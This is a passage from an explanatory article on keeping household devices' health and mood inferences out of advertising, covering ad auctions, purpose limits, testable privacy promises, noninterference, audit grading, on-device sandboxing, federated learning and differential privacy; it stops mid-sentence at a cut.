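# Keeping household devices' inferences out of advertising: on-device processing, purpose limits and how to verify them

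## What household devices infer, and how an inference becomes revenue

Smart speakers, televisions, cameras, thermostats and wearables carry sensors that run for much of the day. The sensors record raw signals, which are uninterpreted data such as audio samples, video frames and radar returns. Software on the device or on the maker's servers turns these signals into inferences, which are conclusions about a person or household, such as that someone is asleep, that someone has had a cough for three days, or that the couple in the kitchen are arguing. Makers offer these inferences as features that plenty of buyers want, but the same inferences also help advertisers and shops sell things. Keeping the two uses apart is partly a matter of engineering and partly a matter of proof, because buyers cannot see where an inference goes once the software has made it.

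Makers of cheap hardware have the strongest incentive to earn money from advertising. *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (O'Keeffe, 2026) gives the example of Vizio, a television maker that Walmart bought for $2.3 billion. Vizio had a negative gross profit on its devices and a positive one on advertising and services. A company in that position has a continuing reason to find a use for whatever its sensors pick up.

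### One night of coughing

One example is a hypothetical bedroom speaker that detects coughing, sleep and low mood. It is similar to Google's second-generation Nest Hub, a bedside display launched in 2021. *Contactless Sleep Sensing in Nest Hub* (Dixon and Lee, 2021) describes how the display works, and the hypothetical speaker can use the same design.

In Google's design, a small radar detects when someone lies down, and a model classifies the radar stream as absent, awake or asleep. The cough software starts processing sound from the microphone only once the person is asleep. It converts the audio into something like a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and passes this to a convolutional neural network, a classifier that is good at recognising shapes in pictures. The network continuously estimates the probability that someone is coughing or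 snoring. By morning the software has turned these probabilities into a cough count, the minutes of snoring and a timeline. The device sends no raw audio to Google's servers, but the user can choose to save the counts to Google Fit, the company's health-tracking service.

Suppose the cough count is 41, after 38 and 44 on the previous two nights, in a bedroom where 3 is normal. A line or two of code can then infer that someone there has had a cough for three days and save this to an inference store, meaning any database, log, index or model memory that holds such conclusions. The code needs only the counts, not the microphone, so it can run on the speaker, in a phone app or in a data centre. A maker can therefore truthfully say that it processes all the bedroom's audio on the speaker, and still draw the commercially interesting conclusion somewhere else.

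### Wearables that summarise the day

Google's display does not try to infer low mood. Speech is the main source of information about mood and family life, and by late 2026 a small market existed for devices that process speech all day. *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* (Klosowski, 2026) lists the Apple Watch, Amazon's Bee, and pendants and rings from dozens of smaller companies. Apple's version, Siri Recap, takes notes on the wearer's conversations and produces short summaries. It was part of the September launch covered in Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026).

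Apple says the watch processes audio in an isolated part of its chip that neither the operating system nor Apple can read, then deletes it. The paired iPhone transcribes the speech and condenses it to less than half its length, and Apple's servers turn the condensed text into the summary. Amazon's Bee also discards the audio, but it keeps a word-for-word transcript. The reviewer in Mint's *Your Apple Watch can listen in on conversations* wore both devices for a week and used Bee's transcript to settle with her husband which of them should have been minding the children. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*, Bee also reports trends in how the wearer feels and "shifts in your relationships".

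These devices make inferences about people who never bought one. IBTimes UK's *Apple Watch Sparks Privacy Fears* describes a test by the news site 404 Media in which Siri Recap captured parts of a partner's therapy session and a private phone call from another room. Apple and Amazon both say their employees cannot read the results. Still, a few lines of text summarizing a therapy session are far better evidence of low mood than anything a cough detector could produce.

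### How an advertisement is chosen and priced

Most online advertisements reach the screen through an auction that takes milliseconds. The Markup (2023) describes one. As a web page loads, it signals that it has an empty slot and sends whatever data it has about the reader. An advertising platform opens the auction, and bidders check the data against the groups they want to reach. One bidder matches the reader to a group called "Health & Fitness::Depression", bids the most, and its advertisement fills the slot. The industry calls such a group an audience segment. In practice, it is a label attached to a person, a browser or a household.

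Staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, say that ad buyers have pushed publishers to disclose as much about the viewer as possible, since detail raises the price of the ad slot. They also say that the data goes to potentially dozens of bidders at once, although only the winner uses it to show an ad. The FTC alleged that one data broker, Mobilewalla, collected and kept data from auctions it had lost.

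A large platform can also run the whole auction itself. Jon Loomer's *How to Win the Meta Ad Auction* explains that Meta weighs three factors: the bid, the estimated chance that this particular person will act on the advertisement, and the advertisement's quality. Meta combines them into a single score, and The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* notes that a lower bid can win if the estimated chance of action is high enough. Machine-learning models make that estimate, and an inference drawn from a cough becomes worth money when it informs them.

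To use made-up but reasonable numbers, suppose a maker of cough syrup will pay $5 for a new customer. If it knows nothing about the people who see its ad, one in 5,000 buys, so showing the ad 1,000 times is worth 1,000 × 1/5,000 × $5 = $1. Among people labelled "respiratory illness this week", one in 1,000 buys, so 1,000 showings are worth $5. The label adds $4 per 1,000 showings, and whoever supplies it can charge part of that.

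Google's *Tips for using third-party audience lists* puts the fee for using another company's label at $0.50 to more than $2 per thousand showings, on top of the price of the ad space. Advertisers also pay this fee when they use a label to exclude people, so a label can earn money from ads that the people it describes never see. Skydeo's listing *Epsilon Conditions Memory Loss* offers 454,251 people from households that reported memory loss, at $1.75 per thousand showings. Ten showings to each person would bring in just under $8,000, and the seller could still rent the label to other advertisers.

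Such labels seem to improve advertising results, but it is hard to say by how much in general. AdExchanger's *How Dstillery and PurpleLab Are Targeting Pharma Ads Without Personal Identifiable Information* reports a claim by a company that sells the service: health-condition data cut one client's cost per customer by 84%, compared with matching advertisements to page content alone. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, posted in 2025 but written roughly a decade earlier, cites an industry-funded estimate that targeted advertisements cost about 2.5 times as much as randomly presented ones, and notes that scholars have criticised the estimate's methods.

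The recording would be nearly useless in such an auction. Eight hours of ordinary speech-quality audio come to around 900 megabytes, and a bidder with a few milliseconds to decide cannot listen to any of it. A label such as "Respiratory illness this week" is 29 characters, and bid requests already have a field for it. *Audience Targeting in DOOH*, by Trillboards, a company that sells advertising on public screens, describes a similar process with cameras. Software on the screen analyses the people in front of it, and the bid request carries short labels such as "family_unit". A label also lasts longer than the recording, is easy to copy, and can be used by advertisers selling different products.

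### Four ways to earn from the label

A device's maker can use an inference to target its own advertisements. Amazon patented a version of this for speakers. In the first claim of *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users*, a speaker processes a voice, generates one tag for a sore throat and another for an excited mood, and sends both to a server, where they become targeting criteria for the audio that the speaker then plays. A patent is not evidence of a product, and Iqbal et al. (2023), who ran experiments on Echo speakers and advertising, noted that Amazon did not use voice recordings directly to target advertisements. But when customers sued, Amazon argued that transaction records are different from the voice recordings of the orders and may inform advertisements, according to Search Engine Land's *Alexa users claim Amazon is using voice recordings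 to target ads*. A federal appeals court sided with the company because its privacy notice had disclosed the practice, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Prevails In Privacy Battle Over Alexa Ad Targeting*. In an example from Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Studio*, a customer who buys a pregnancy test by voice can delete the recording, but Amazon keeps the record of the purchase.

Most people who worry about this have in mind the sale or sharing of the label, and a market for such labels exists. The 650,000 labels in The Markup's *From Heavy Purchasers of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) include ones for insomnia, asthma, sleep apnea and depression. A WIRED investigation that ClearHealthCosts (2025) republished found lists of people believed to have chronic illnesses on offer through Google's advertising platform, in categories that Google's public policies ostensibly ban.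 A label can also get out without a sale. Amazon's *Interest-Based Ads* (2025) says that the company does not sell personal information, but that third parties may assume that anyone who clicks on a personalised advertisement belongs to the group it targets. If a cough syrup maker targets the group "coughing this week", it can infer that anyone who clicks on its advertisement has that label.

The assistant can also upsell by making the offer itself. GearBrain's *Amazon wants Alexa to spot signs of illness* describes a drawing in the same Amazon patent. A woman who is coughing and sniffing tells Alexa that she is hungry. Alexa suggests a recipe for chicken soup, she declines, and Alexa offers cough drops with one-hour delivery. This was a sketch when Amazon filed the patent in 2017, but the means to sell this way now exist. Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?*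 (2026) announces conversational advertisements on Alexa devices, with automatic enrolment for companies that already run sponsored campaigns. Two weeks later, Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) introduced advertisements on the Echo Show that let customers complete a purchase within the conversation. In its example, Alexa suggests a pepperoni pizza because past conversations revealed the customer's favourite toppings. Neither announcement mentions health. But Alexa could make this kind of offer without any inferred label leaving the device, so a promise that covers only outgoing data would not prevent it.

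The least visible route is training. A company can match a few thousand households' cough labels with their purchases and use them to teach an advertising model which shopping patterns go with a cough. The model can then identify coughing households that don't own a speaker. Amazon's advertising notice lists "improving our advertising services" among its uses of personal information. In *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, Amazon says that it trains machine-learning models on Alexa interactions and may keep the trained systems after deleting the data. Neither document links cough counts to an advertising model, but they show that deletion, as companies commonly define it, does not necessarily remove what a model has already learned.

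### Purpose limits, and two kinds of barrier

The usual legal answer to all four is purpose limitation. *To Be Compatible or Not To Be Compatible*, a guide for makers of connected devices by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that a company must collect data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and that any further use must be compatible with them. Its example of a breach is collecting data for security and then using it for advertising. A speaker that counts coughs "to help you understand your sleep" and then uses the count to sell cough drops looks like the same breach, though the legal tests of compatibility vary by jurisdiction and leave room for argument. A maker that states its purpose as "to personalise and improve our services" has much more room to argue that a later use is compatible.

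A company can back purpose limitation, which is a rule about what it does with data, with a policy barrier or an architectural one. Under a policy barrier, the company could use the data for advertising but promises not to. An architectural barrier means it would first have to change something outsiders can observe, such as the device's network traffic, its published software or a switch on its case. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported two architectural barriers in the Nest Hub: the device processes the sound of coughs and snores itself, and it has a hardware switch that disables the microphone. Google also stressed that it does not use the sleep data for personalised advertisements, which is a policy barrier. The cough count is the part of the data an advertiser would pay for, and once a user has saved it to Google Fit, only that policy keeps it out of the advertising system.

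A company can change a policy limit on how it uses data by editing a document, without changing any hardware. Meta (2025) announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would personalise advertisements using people's interactions with its AI features. Users could not opt out (Nusca, 2025, *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*), though Meta excluded some conversations automatically. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records the same event as a revision of the privacy policy. Policies are still worth having because a regulator can act when a company breaks a written promise. Limits built into a device's architecture can also change, since most household devices accept software updates from the maker, and a change is observable only if somebody is looking.

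Three designs put these ideas into practice, and a maker can combine them. The first keeps the inference on the device, so the speaker counts coughs, shows the count on its own screen and sends it nowhere. The maker then can't sell the count or use it for central training, but the speaker itself can still use it to pitch products. The second deletes the audio as soon as the classifier has processed it. This protects against later misuse of the recordings, such as running a new model on last year's breathing to detect depression, but it doesn't limit how the maker uses the classifier's label. The third sends the count to the maker's servers, where the owner can see it on a phone or share it with a doctor, and stores it separately from every advertising system. Separation preserves the most features but is the hardest to check from outside, because the speaker's network traffic looks the same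 whether or not the advertising system can read the stored data.

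## Stating the promise so that it can be tested

Makers will want to describe whichever design they choose in a short phrase on the box. Common phrases are "encrypted", "processed on your device" and "we do not sell your data". All three can be true of a speaker that counts coughs and uses the count to choose which advertisements to play, so a tester who confirmed them would still not know whether the speaker keeps its inferences out of advertising.

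### An encrypted toilet camera

In October 2025 Kohler, an American maker of bathroom fittings, announced the Dekoda, a $599 camera that clips inside a toilet bowl and looks for blood, dehydration and signs of poor gut health. Athletech News reported at the launch that fingerprint authentication and "end-to-end encryption" would keep the user's information private. Most people know the term from messaging apps, where it means that only the sender and recipient can read a message, not the company carrying it. Simon Fondrie-Teitler, a software engineer and former technology adviser to the FTC, noticed that the Dekoda had no feature for sharing data with other users, so he asked Kohler who was at the other end.

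Kohler described its smart toilet camera as "end-to-end encrypted", but the company itself could decrypt the data. PetaPixel's *Kohler's 'End-to-End Encrypted' Smart Toilet Camera Isn't Actually Very Private* (2025) quotes Kohler's explanation that the data travels to its systems, "where it is decrypted and processed to provide our service". This is ordinary TLS, the encryption that nearly every website uses. It stops an eavesdropper on the network from reading the pictures, but not Kohler. The company said it also had technical safeguards and governance controls to keep employees away from identifiable images. According to Thubron, in *Kohler's $600 AI toilet camera sparks major privacy concerns*, its privacy policy let it use anonymised data, and share it with third parties, for purposes that included promoting its business and, if the user consented, training AI models. None of this coverage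 accuses Kohler of using the images to target advertisements.

Kohler replied that it had used "end-to-end" to mean encryption between its users, as senders, and Kohler Health, as the recipient. flyingpenguin's *Bottom Line on Kohler Toilet E2EE Claims* defends Kohler, arguing that the term never had one agreed meaning and that the company was open about being one of the ends. That is a fair description of Kohler's emails, but a buyer reading the launch publicity hadn't seen them. If the term is that loose, makers have a reason to name both ends and say who holds the keys. A later article, T3's *This latest health tracker clips to your toilet, guess why*, describes the protection less impressively but much more informatively, as encryption between the device and Kohler's systems.

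### What the other two phrases leave out

The promise "processed on your device" has a different gap. As Chung and Badhe (2026) point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, running a model locally settles only where the computation happens. The cough count can still leave the device by several routes, or egress paths, including telemetry (the usage and diagnostic records that a device sends to its maker), crash reports and requests for advertisements.

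"We do not sell your data" covers one kind of transaction. A company can keep that promise and still share the data. NowIncluded states in its consumer health data notice that it does not sell such data but may disclose it to processors, service providers and contractors. Such sharing may be harmless, since a company that rents its servers has to store data on someone else's machines. A company can also build consumer profiles and target advertisements without selling data, and K Health (2025) lists both among its uses of consumer health data.

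A promise that a tester could catch a maker breaking has to name six things.

| The promise names | On the bedroom speaker, for example |
|---|---|
| The form of the data | Audio (raw signal), a spectrogram (features, the numbers a classifier works from), "a cough for three days" (inference), 41 (event count) |
| The boundary | The speaker itself, the home network, or the maker's sleep-report servers |
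| The recipients | The owner's phone, a doctor, a hosting company, or nobody |
| The retention time | Seconds for audio, weeks for counts |
| The exceptions | Crash reports, court orders, features the owner switches on |
| The software version | 4.2 |

The software version is easy to forget, but a test of version 4.2 is not evidence about 4.3, which the speaker may install overnight.

Here is how the maker of the speaker might rewrite the three phrases, with invented but reasonable numbers. "Processed on your device" becomes:

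> In version 4.2, audio, spectrograms, cough counts, and sleep and mood inferences stay on the speaker. Neither we nor anyone else receives them, and crash reports do not contain them. The speaker erases audio and spectrograms within 10 seconds and everything else after 30 days. The only exception is that if you turn on phone sync, your phone receives the nightly cough count and keeps it until you delete it.

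"Encrypted" becomes:

> In version 4.2, phone sync encrypts each cough count with a key that only your speaker and your phone hold. Our servers pass the encrypted count along and delete it within 7 days. We cannot read the count, but we can see when each upload happened and how large it was.

An owner can partly check without equipment whether the company holds a key to the counts. If customer support can restore the old counts to someone who has lost the phone, the speaker and every password, the company already had a key.

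"We do not sell your data" needs the most work, because the buyer's worry was never only about selling:

> From version 4.2 on, no advertising software uses your cough counts, your sleep and mood inferences, anything computed from them, or any model trained on them. Advertising software is any software that chooses, prices, delivers or measures advertisements or paid suggestions, whether it is ours or anyone else's and whether it runs on the speaker or elsewhere. This promise holds for as long as any copy of the data or models exists. It has no exceptions, and no setting turns it off.

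### Keeping one promise and breaking the other

The testable versions of "processed on your device" and "encrypted" are mostly confinement promises, meaning that specified data will not leave a specified boundary. The testable version of "we do not sell your data" is a non-use promise, meaning that specified data will not affect a specified activity, wherever the data is stored.

A maker can keep a promise that a speaker's cough counts will stay at home while breaking a promise not to use them for advertising, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the maker sends the same fifty advertisements to every speaker each morning, and the speaker plays the one for cough drops whenever the count passes 20. No count leaves the bedroom, but the count has selected the advertisement. Now suppose the speaker uploads every count so that the owner can show a doctor a chart, and no advertising system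 ever reads the counts. The maker has then broken the first promise but not the second.

The cough-drop speaker can also break confinement through billing. If it reports which advertisement it played so that the maker can bill the advertiser, anyone who knows the rule can work out that the count was above 20.

### A formula for non-use

Computer scientists have had a precise version of non-use for over forty years. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, were thinking of computers that many people share, some of them with secrets. They modelled the computer as a machine that accepts commands from its users and shows each user some output. Take any sequence of commands w, and let w − G be the same sequence with every command from a group of users G struck out. The group does not interfere with another user u if, for every possible w,

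output to u after w = output to u after (w − G)

In other words, u sees exactly what u would have seen if the group had never touched the machine. They called this property noninterference.

On the speaker, coughs take the place of the group's commands, and advertising takes the place of what u sees. One adjustment is necessary. Advertising auctions depend on rival bids and some chance, so two identical households may hear different advertisements on the same evening. The fair comparison is between probabilities. Let h be the protected inference, x everything else the system knows, and A(x, h) the commercial output, meaning which advertisement or paid suggestion appears, when, at what price, and what the system reports about it afterwards. Non-use then requires that

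Pr[A(x, h) = a] = Pr[A(x, h′) = a] for every x, a, h and h′

If a household where nobody is coughing hears the cough-syrup advertisement on 2% of evenings, the same household must also hear it on 2% of evenings when someone has a three-day cough and nothing else has changed.

Taking "nothing else changed" literally can make a test miss a leak. If a tester edits the stored label from "cough" to "no cough" but leaves the number 41 in a log, the advertisements may stay the same because the advertising system was reading the log. The 1982 definition avoids this by removing the commands themselves, which also removes all their later effects. The equivalent for the speaker is to vary the coughing that reaches the microphone and let the software recompute everything that depends on it.

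The formula also permits guesses that many owners would dislike. If someone in the house buys throat lozenges from the maker's shop, the advertising system can guess at a cough from the purchase. The equation still holds because the purchase belongs to x. Goguen and Meseguer say explicitly that their approach does not deal with people inferring forbidden information from information they are allowed to have. Hearing a cough-syrup advertisement therefore doesn't prove that the maker broke its promise.

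The same equation covers confinement if we change A from the advertising to everything that crosses the boundary, and Goguen and Meseguer list confinement among the policies their framework can express. This version is so strict that a speaker fails if it uploads a perfectly encrypted file only on nights with coughing, because the file's existence reveals the coughing.

The two promises need different tests. One readable packet containing the cough count disproves the confinement promise. No single advertisement can disprove the non-use promise, because that promise is about how two situations compare. A tester has to run both situations many times. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that simply outlawing certain behaviours does not capture a security property.

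Goguen and Meseguer also insisted on separating the policy, which states what must hold, from the system, which may or may not satisfy it. They wanted designers to find out what users need, write it as a formal requirement, model the system, and then prove that the model meets the requirement. Someone must still check that the code matches the model. When a household device's code is secret, an outsider will rarely be able to produce a proof and has to grade weaker evidence instead.

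### Grading the evidence

Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, designed an audit method for this, intended for AI features built into phone and computer operating systems. Most of it also applies to a speaker.

The auditor first draws a feature boundary around one capability and everything it depends on: data sources, models, memory, tools, network routes, logs and updates. For "count coughs overnight and show the total in the morning", the boundary includes the radar, the microphone, the classifier, the stored counts, the phone app, the crash reports and the update channel. The auditor also records the version, region, account and settings, and whose access is being tested, because a feature that hides the counts from a houseguest may not hide them from a repair technician. The auditor does this before there are any results, so that nobody can later redraw the boundary to leave out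 an inconvenient data path.

The auditor then looks for six kinds of privacy failure:

- Access expansion, where a feature reaches data its task doesn't need. The cough counter reads the family calendar.
- Context assembly and collapse, where information from one part of life shapes another. Bedroom data changes what the speaker says in front of visitors.
- Inference amplification, where the software produces a sensitive fact that no source contained. Poor sleep plus fewer phone calls becomes "low mood".
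- Persistence and secondary use, where data outlives its task. Last winter's counts are still there for a new marketing model.
- Actionable disclosure, where the assistant acts on information it should have left alone. It mentions the cough in a message to a colleague.
- Governance drift, where an update or a new policy widens access after the review. Microsoft's 2024 redesign of Recall, a Windows feature that saves searchable screenshots, changed the opt-in and isolation rules enough to make any earlier review out of date.

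The next step is to score the controls from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: data access, limits on mixing contexts and drawing inferences, retention, control of tools and outgoing routes, and accountability. A 0 means a control is absent, 1 that it is nominal, 2 that it is specific to the feature, and 3 that it is robust.

The strength of the evidence is graded separately, from E1 to E4. For the speaker's promise to erase counts after 30 days, a sentence in the privacy policy is E1. A published design that lists every place where counts are stored, and when they are erased from each, is E2. A log from a real speaker showing that the counts were gone on day 31 is E3. For E4, the auditor needs a set of tests that includes attempts to find counts that should have been erased, a statement of what the tests covered and how uncertain they are, and repeat tests after updates. A score of 1 requires at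 least E1, a score of 2 requires at least E2, and a score of 3 requires E4 evidence that matches the claim.

Perhaps the most useful rule is that missing information can't count as evidence. If the maker's documents don't show whether crash reports include cough counts, the auditor marks that path "undetermined". If the answer could change the result, the whole dimension becomes undetermined too. The auditor can score the dimension 0 only with positive evidence that the control is missing or contradicted, and can mark the path "not applicable" only with evidence that it doesn't exist. If the path leads into a separately defined system, the auditor marks it "adjacent" and can't make a claim about the whole product until someone has evaluated that system too.

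Chung and Badhe treat clean test results similarly. In their invented example, a meeting assistant has 48 opportunities to use forbidden data, and the test finds no violations. They still call the result inconclusive unless the auditor set the test coverage in advance and repeated the tests after software changes.

### Four systems on paper

Chung and Badhe applied the method to four systems, using public documents. The first, the 2025 text-only version of Apple Foundation Models, lets apps call a language model on an Apple device. The second, Private Cloud Compute, is Apple's service for AI requests that go to its servers, built so that outsiders can check what software the servers run. The third, Android AICore, runs Google's Gemini Nano model on phones. The fourth is Recall.

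| Dimension | Apple Foundation Models | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Android AICore | Microsoft Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contexts and inferences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retention | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tools and outgoing routes | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Accountability | Undetermined | 1 | Undetermined | 1 |

The row of undetermined scores matters most for anyone worried about data being sent elsewhere. In all four cases, the documents do not make clear what notice people would get when a feature calls a tool or sends something out. The 1s in the top two rows mean that the documents describe coarse limits, such as which account can read the data, but not limits on what a particular task may use or infer.

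The table is not suitable for ranking the products. Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical scores, but Apple specifies that its servers do not keep requests, while Microsoft specifies what Recall keeps and for how long. The lack of a 3 is not strong evidence against a product either, because documents alone are not normally enough for that score. The strongest evidence in the exercise was an independent examination of Private Cloud Compute. It covered only the controls on how Apple provisions the servers, so Chung and Badhe gave it an E3 for those controls alone.

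They ran no tests on devices, so the scores describe what the vendors have documented and not how the products behave. Their employer, Google, makes one of the four systems. A second person scored the same systems and agreed on 19 of 20 items, but the second scorer was a Google colleague using a guide that one of the authors had written, and 12 of the 20 items were in dimensions where every system got the same score. They disagreed on AICore's accountability, which the author had scored 1 and the colleague had marked undetermined. The published table uses the colleague's less flattering answer. Google's cloud service, Private AI Compute, was not among the four.

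The threat model is the bigger limitation for the bedroom speaker. Chung and Badhe treat the maker as "semi-trusted", meaning that it may choose broad defaults, keep data carelessly or loosen its rules over time, but does not forge evidence or set out to take all the data. This covers a maker that drifts into using cough counts for advertising, but not one that lies about doing so. The scoring table also has no row for advertising, so an auditor has to enter the non-use promise as a separate claim. If the maker's honesty is in doubt, the auditor also has to find evidence from a source other than the maker.

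## Keeping sensing and inference on the device

An outsider can check some facts about a device without the maker's help, such as whether a piece of software on an Android phone has permission to use the internet. Google built Private Compute Core around that check. Introduced with Android 12, it is a closed-off part of the system for features that process what the phone hears, sees and shows on its screen. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) is an insider's account of the design, and the maker of the bedroom speaker could copy most of that design.

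### A sandbox with one open-source exit

The inference code is in a closed-source package called Android System Intelligence. It captions audio playing on the phone, names songs playing nearby and suggests replies to messages. It has very broad access, including to the background microphone, text messages, the call log, contacts and location. But it lacks Android's internet permission, so it cannot open its own connection. Google reasons that broad access is acceptable as long as the data has almost no way out.

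The missing permission would achieve little if the package could pass a cough count to another app with internet access. Android therefore lets the package communicate directly with only a short list of software: the stores for contacts, media and telephony, the system's user interface, and a separate app called Private Compute Services. It blocks all other direct requests to or from the package. Other apps can still use some of the package's features through Android's public interfaces, where the system can limit how often they make requests and what they receive.

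Private Compute Services handles the network traffic. Google publishes the app's source code, and the app offers only a few narrow operations, so a reviewer can read this one app instead of all the inference software. Some data bypasses it, however, because the package also logs performance and stability figures through the Android system itself.

On the bedroom speaker, the cough counter would run without network access. A small open-source program would carry permitted messages, and the counter could not communicate with the music player, shopping assistant or advertising software.

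| Part | What it blocks | What the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for sensor data | Ordinary apps reading the inferences | The operating system, which enforces the other rows too |
| No internet permission | The cough counter opening its own connection | Future system updates, which could grant the permission |
| List of permitted contacts | The counter passing the count to an app that is online | Every program on the list |
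| Open-source exit | Any message outside the published operations | That the installed app matches the published code, and that the closed code gives it only what the policy allows |

The last row omits a weakness. Google publishes the rules for which statistics may leave, but closed code inside the sandbox enforces some of them.

Small leaks also need attention. When Android suggests replies above the keyboard, it draws them so that the keyboard app can't read them. The app can still detect how many suggestions are showing, so it could infer their content if the list narrowed with every letter typed. Android therefore stops narrowing the list after a few keystrokes. A speaker that brightened its screen after each cough would similarly reveal coughs to any app that can read the brightness setting.

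All of this supports only the confinement promise, since code inside the sandbox could still choose an advertisement for the device's own screen.

### Model downloads and federated learning

Even a strictly local speaker will probably need new models, and its download requests can reveal what it has heard. If it fetches a model for asthmatic wheezing only after detecting wheezing, the request reveals the wheezing to the server. Google's exit app restricts ordinary downloads to models specified in advance and common to all users. For lookups that do depend on the user, it supports private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for retrieving a record without revealing to the server which one was retrieved. One Android feature, which keeps the screen lit while someone is looking at it, doesn't use the network and gets new models only through app updates.

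The maker may also want to improve the cough model with recordings from real bedrooms. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to thousands of devices, each device adjusts it using its own data, and only the adjustments go back to be averaged. The recordings stay at home, but an adjustment can reveal something about the data behind it. Google therefore combines federated learning with secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of the adjustments.

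In a simple version of secure aggregation, two speakers share a random number, say 500. The first adds it to its cough count of 41 and sends 541. The second subtracts it from its count of 3 and sends −497. The server adds the two messages and gets 44, the correct total, without receiving either count. In practice, each speaker does this with many others, using arithmetic that makes a single message look completely random.

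Totals can still reveal data about a single household. Suppose a server receives two totals for last night: 5,212 coughs across 1,000 households, and 5,171 coughs across 999 of them. Subtracting one from the other shows that the remaining household coughed 41 times.

### Noise, and how to read an epsilon

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise. Let M be the procedure that produces a statistic, and let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one household's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible output o,

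Pr[M(D) = o] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = o]

Epsilon (ε) measures how much one household can change the odds of any result. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, as in the formula for non-use, and the statistic is useless because no household can affect it. Larger values allow more accuracy but give less protection.

Suppose each speaker reports once a night whether someone in the household has a cough. It sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a household with a cough as from one without, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

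If 1,000 of 10,000 households are coughing, the maker should expect 750 true yeses and 2,250 false ones, so 30% of the answers would be "yes". Because it knows how the speakers randomise their answers, it can estimate the true share of coughing households as (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 10%. The random error is typically about 0.9 percentage points, which is small enough to follow a flu season. A single "yes" raises the chance that a particular household is coughing from 10% to only 25%.

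That protection weakens quickly with repeated reports. If a household has the same cough for three nights and reports "yes" each time, with fresh randomness, the odds multiply by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and the chance reaches 75%. The epsilons add up to about 3.3. A maker that advertises an epsilon therefore has to say whether it covers one report, a day or the lifetime of the device.

Adding the noise to the total instead reduces the typical error from about 90 households to about one with the same ε, but it requires trusting somebody to add the noise before anyone sees the total. The speakers can share that job by each adding a little noise before secure aggregation.

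These methods protect individual contributions but still allow a model to learn general patterns in the data. Even with strong differential privacy, a model could learn which purchases are associated with a cough, so a non-use promise that covers models is still necessary.

### Closing the other egress paths

A designer who has settled what may leave on purpose still has to deal with features that send data out as a side effect. Chung and Badhe found several around Recall, including web-metadata requests, feedback screenshots and diagnostics, even though Microsoft says that the feature stores and analyses its screenshots locally. On the bedroom speaker, six paths deserve a check:

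- Cloud fallback sends a request to a server when the local model can't handle it. The safest alternative is an error message. If the maker does allow fallback, the owner should learn before it happens what will go where. A maker can also remove the local option later, as Amazon did with local voice processing on some Echo speakers in 2025.
- Crash reports may include a copy of whatever was in memory when the software failed. For a cough counter at three in the morning, that could be bedroom audio. A report can usually make do with the software version and the line of code that failed.
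- Backups copy the inference store to another machine, where the copies may outlive the originals. The maker can leave the store out or encrypt it with a key that only the owner holds.
- Companion apps often reach a device through the maker's servers, even from the next room. A man trying to control his own DJI Romo robot vacuum in this way gained access to about 7,000 of them, according to Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*. DJI's server checked that he was a customer but not which vacuum was his. DJI fixed this in February 2026.
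- Notifications normally pass through Apple's or Google's servers on their way to a phone. "You coughed 41 times" gives away the count, while "Your sleep report is ready" lets the phone fetch the count over the home network.
- Third-party skills, the add-on apps for voice assistants, can send their developers whatever the assistant gives them. The simplest rule is to give them no inferences at all.

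Matic, another vacuum maker, is more careful with its app. Engadget notes that under Matic's privacy policy, maps go to the phone over home Wi-Fi, except in specified cases such as remote use, which sends data through an encrypted cloud connection only with explicit consent. Because the policy is this specific, a tester knows what to look for.

### How much intelligence fits in a speaker

Cloud fallback is most tempting when the local hardware is too small. A language model's memory needs are easy to estimate. A model with three billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes

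3,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.5 GB

The scaling factors that make four-bit storage work typically add another 0.1 to 0.2 GB. Keeping track of the conversation takes about 0.1 MB per token (a word or piece of a word) for a typical design of this size, or roughly 0.4 GB for 4,000 tokens. The total is a little over 2 GB, not counting the operating system and everything else on the device. The processor also has to read nearly the whole model for each new token, so memory that delivers 10 GB per second allows at most six or seven tokens per second.

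A cough classifier is tiny by comparison. One with a million parameters at eight bits each needs 1 MB. The speaker can therefore count coughs and track sleep on cheap hardware, but inferring low mood from what people say is much more demanding. Low mood is the most sensitive of the three inferences, and also the one the maker has the best technical excuse to compute off the device.

Products on sale or announced in 2026 show the same division. The PineVoice, a small speaker with open-source firmware, has 32 MiB of main memory, so a 1.5 GB model is about 45 times too big for it. *PineVoice RISC-V smart speaker supports local wake-word detection for Home Assistant* (Mendoza, 2026) explains that the speaker detects its wake phrase itself, then sends the speech over the home network to another machine in the home, usually one running Home Assistant, an open-source home hub.

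Hubs with more memory can interpret video. According to TecnoAndroid's *SwitchBot AI Hub porta l’AI locale nella smart home con supporto OpenClaw* (2026), SwitchBot's €260 AI Hub recognises faces, summarises events and searches footage from up to eight cameras, all without sending sensitive data to the cloud. Its owner can also talk to the hub through WhatsApp or iMessage, but then the hub's answers, for example about who came home that afternoon, leave the house in a message.

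UGreen sells local intelligence by the tier. Tom's Guide's *Forget Alexa* describes three hubs that the company previewed in September 2026:

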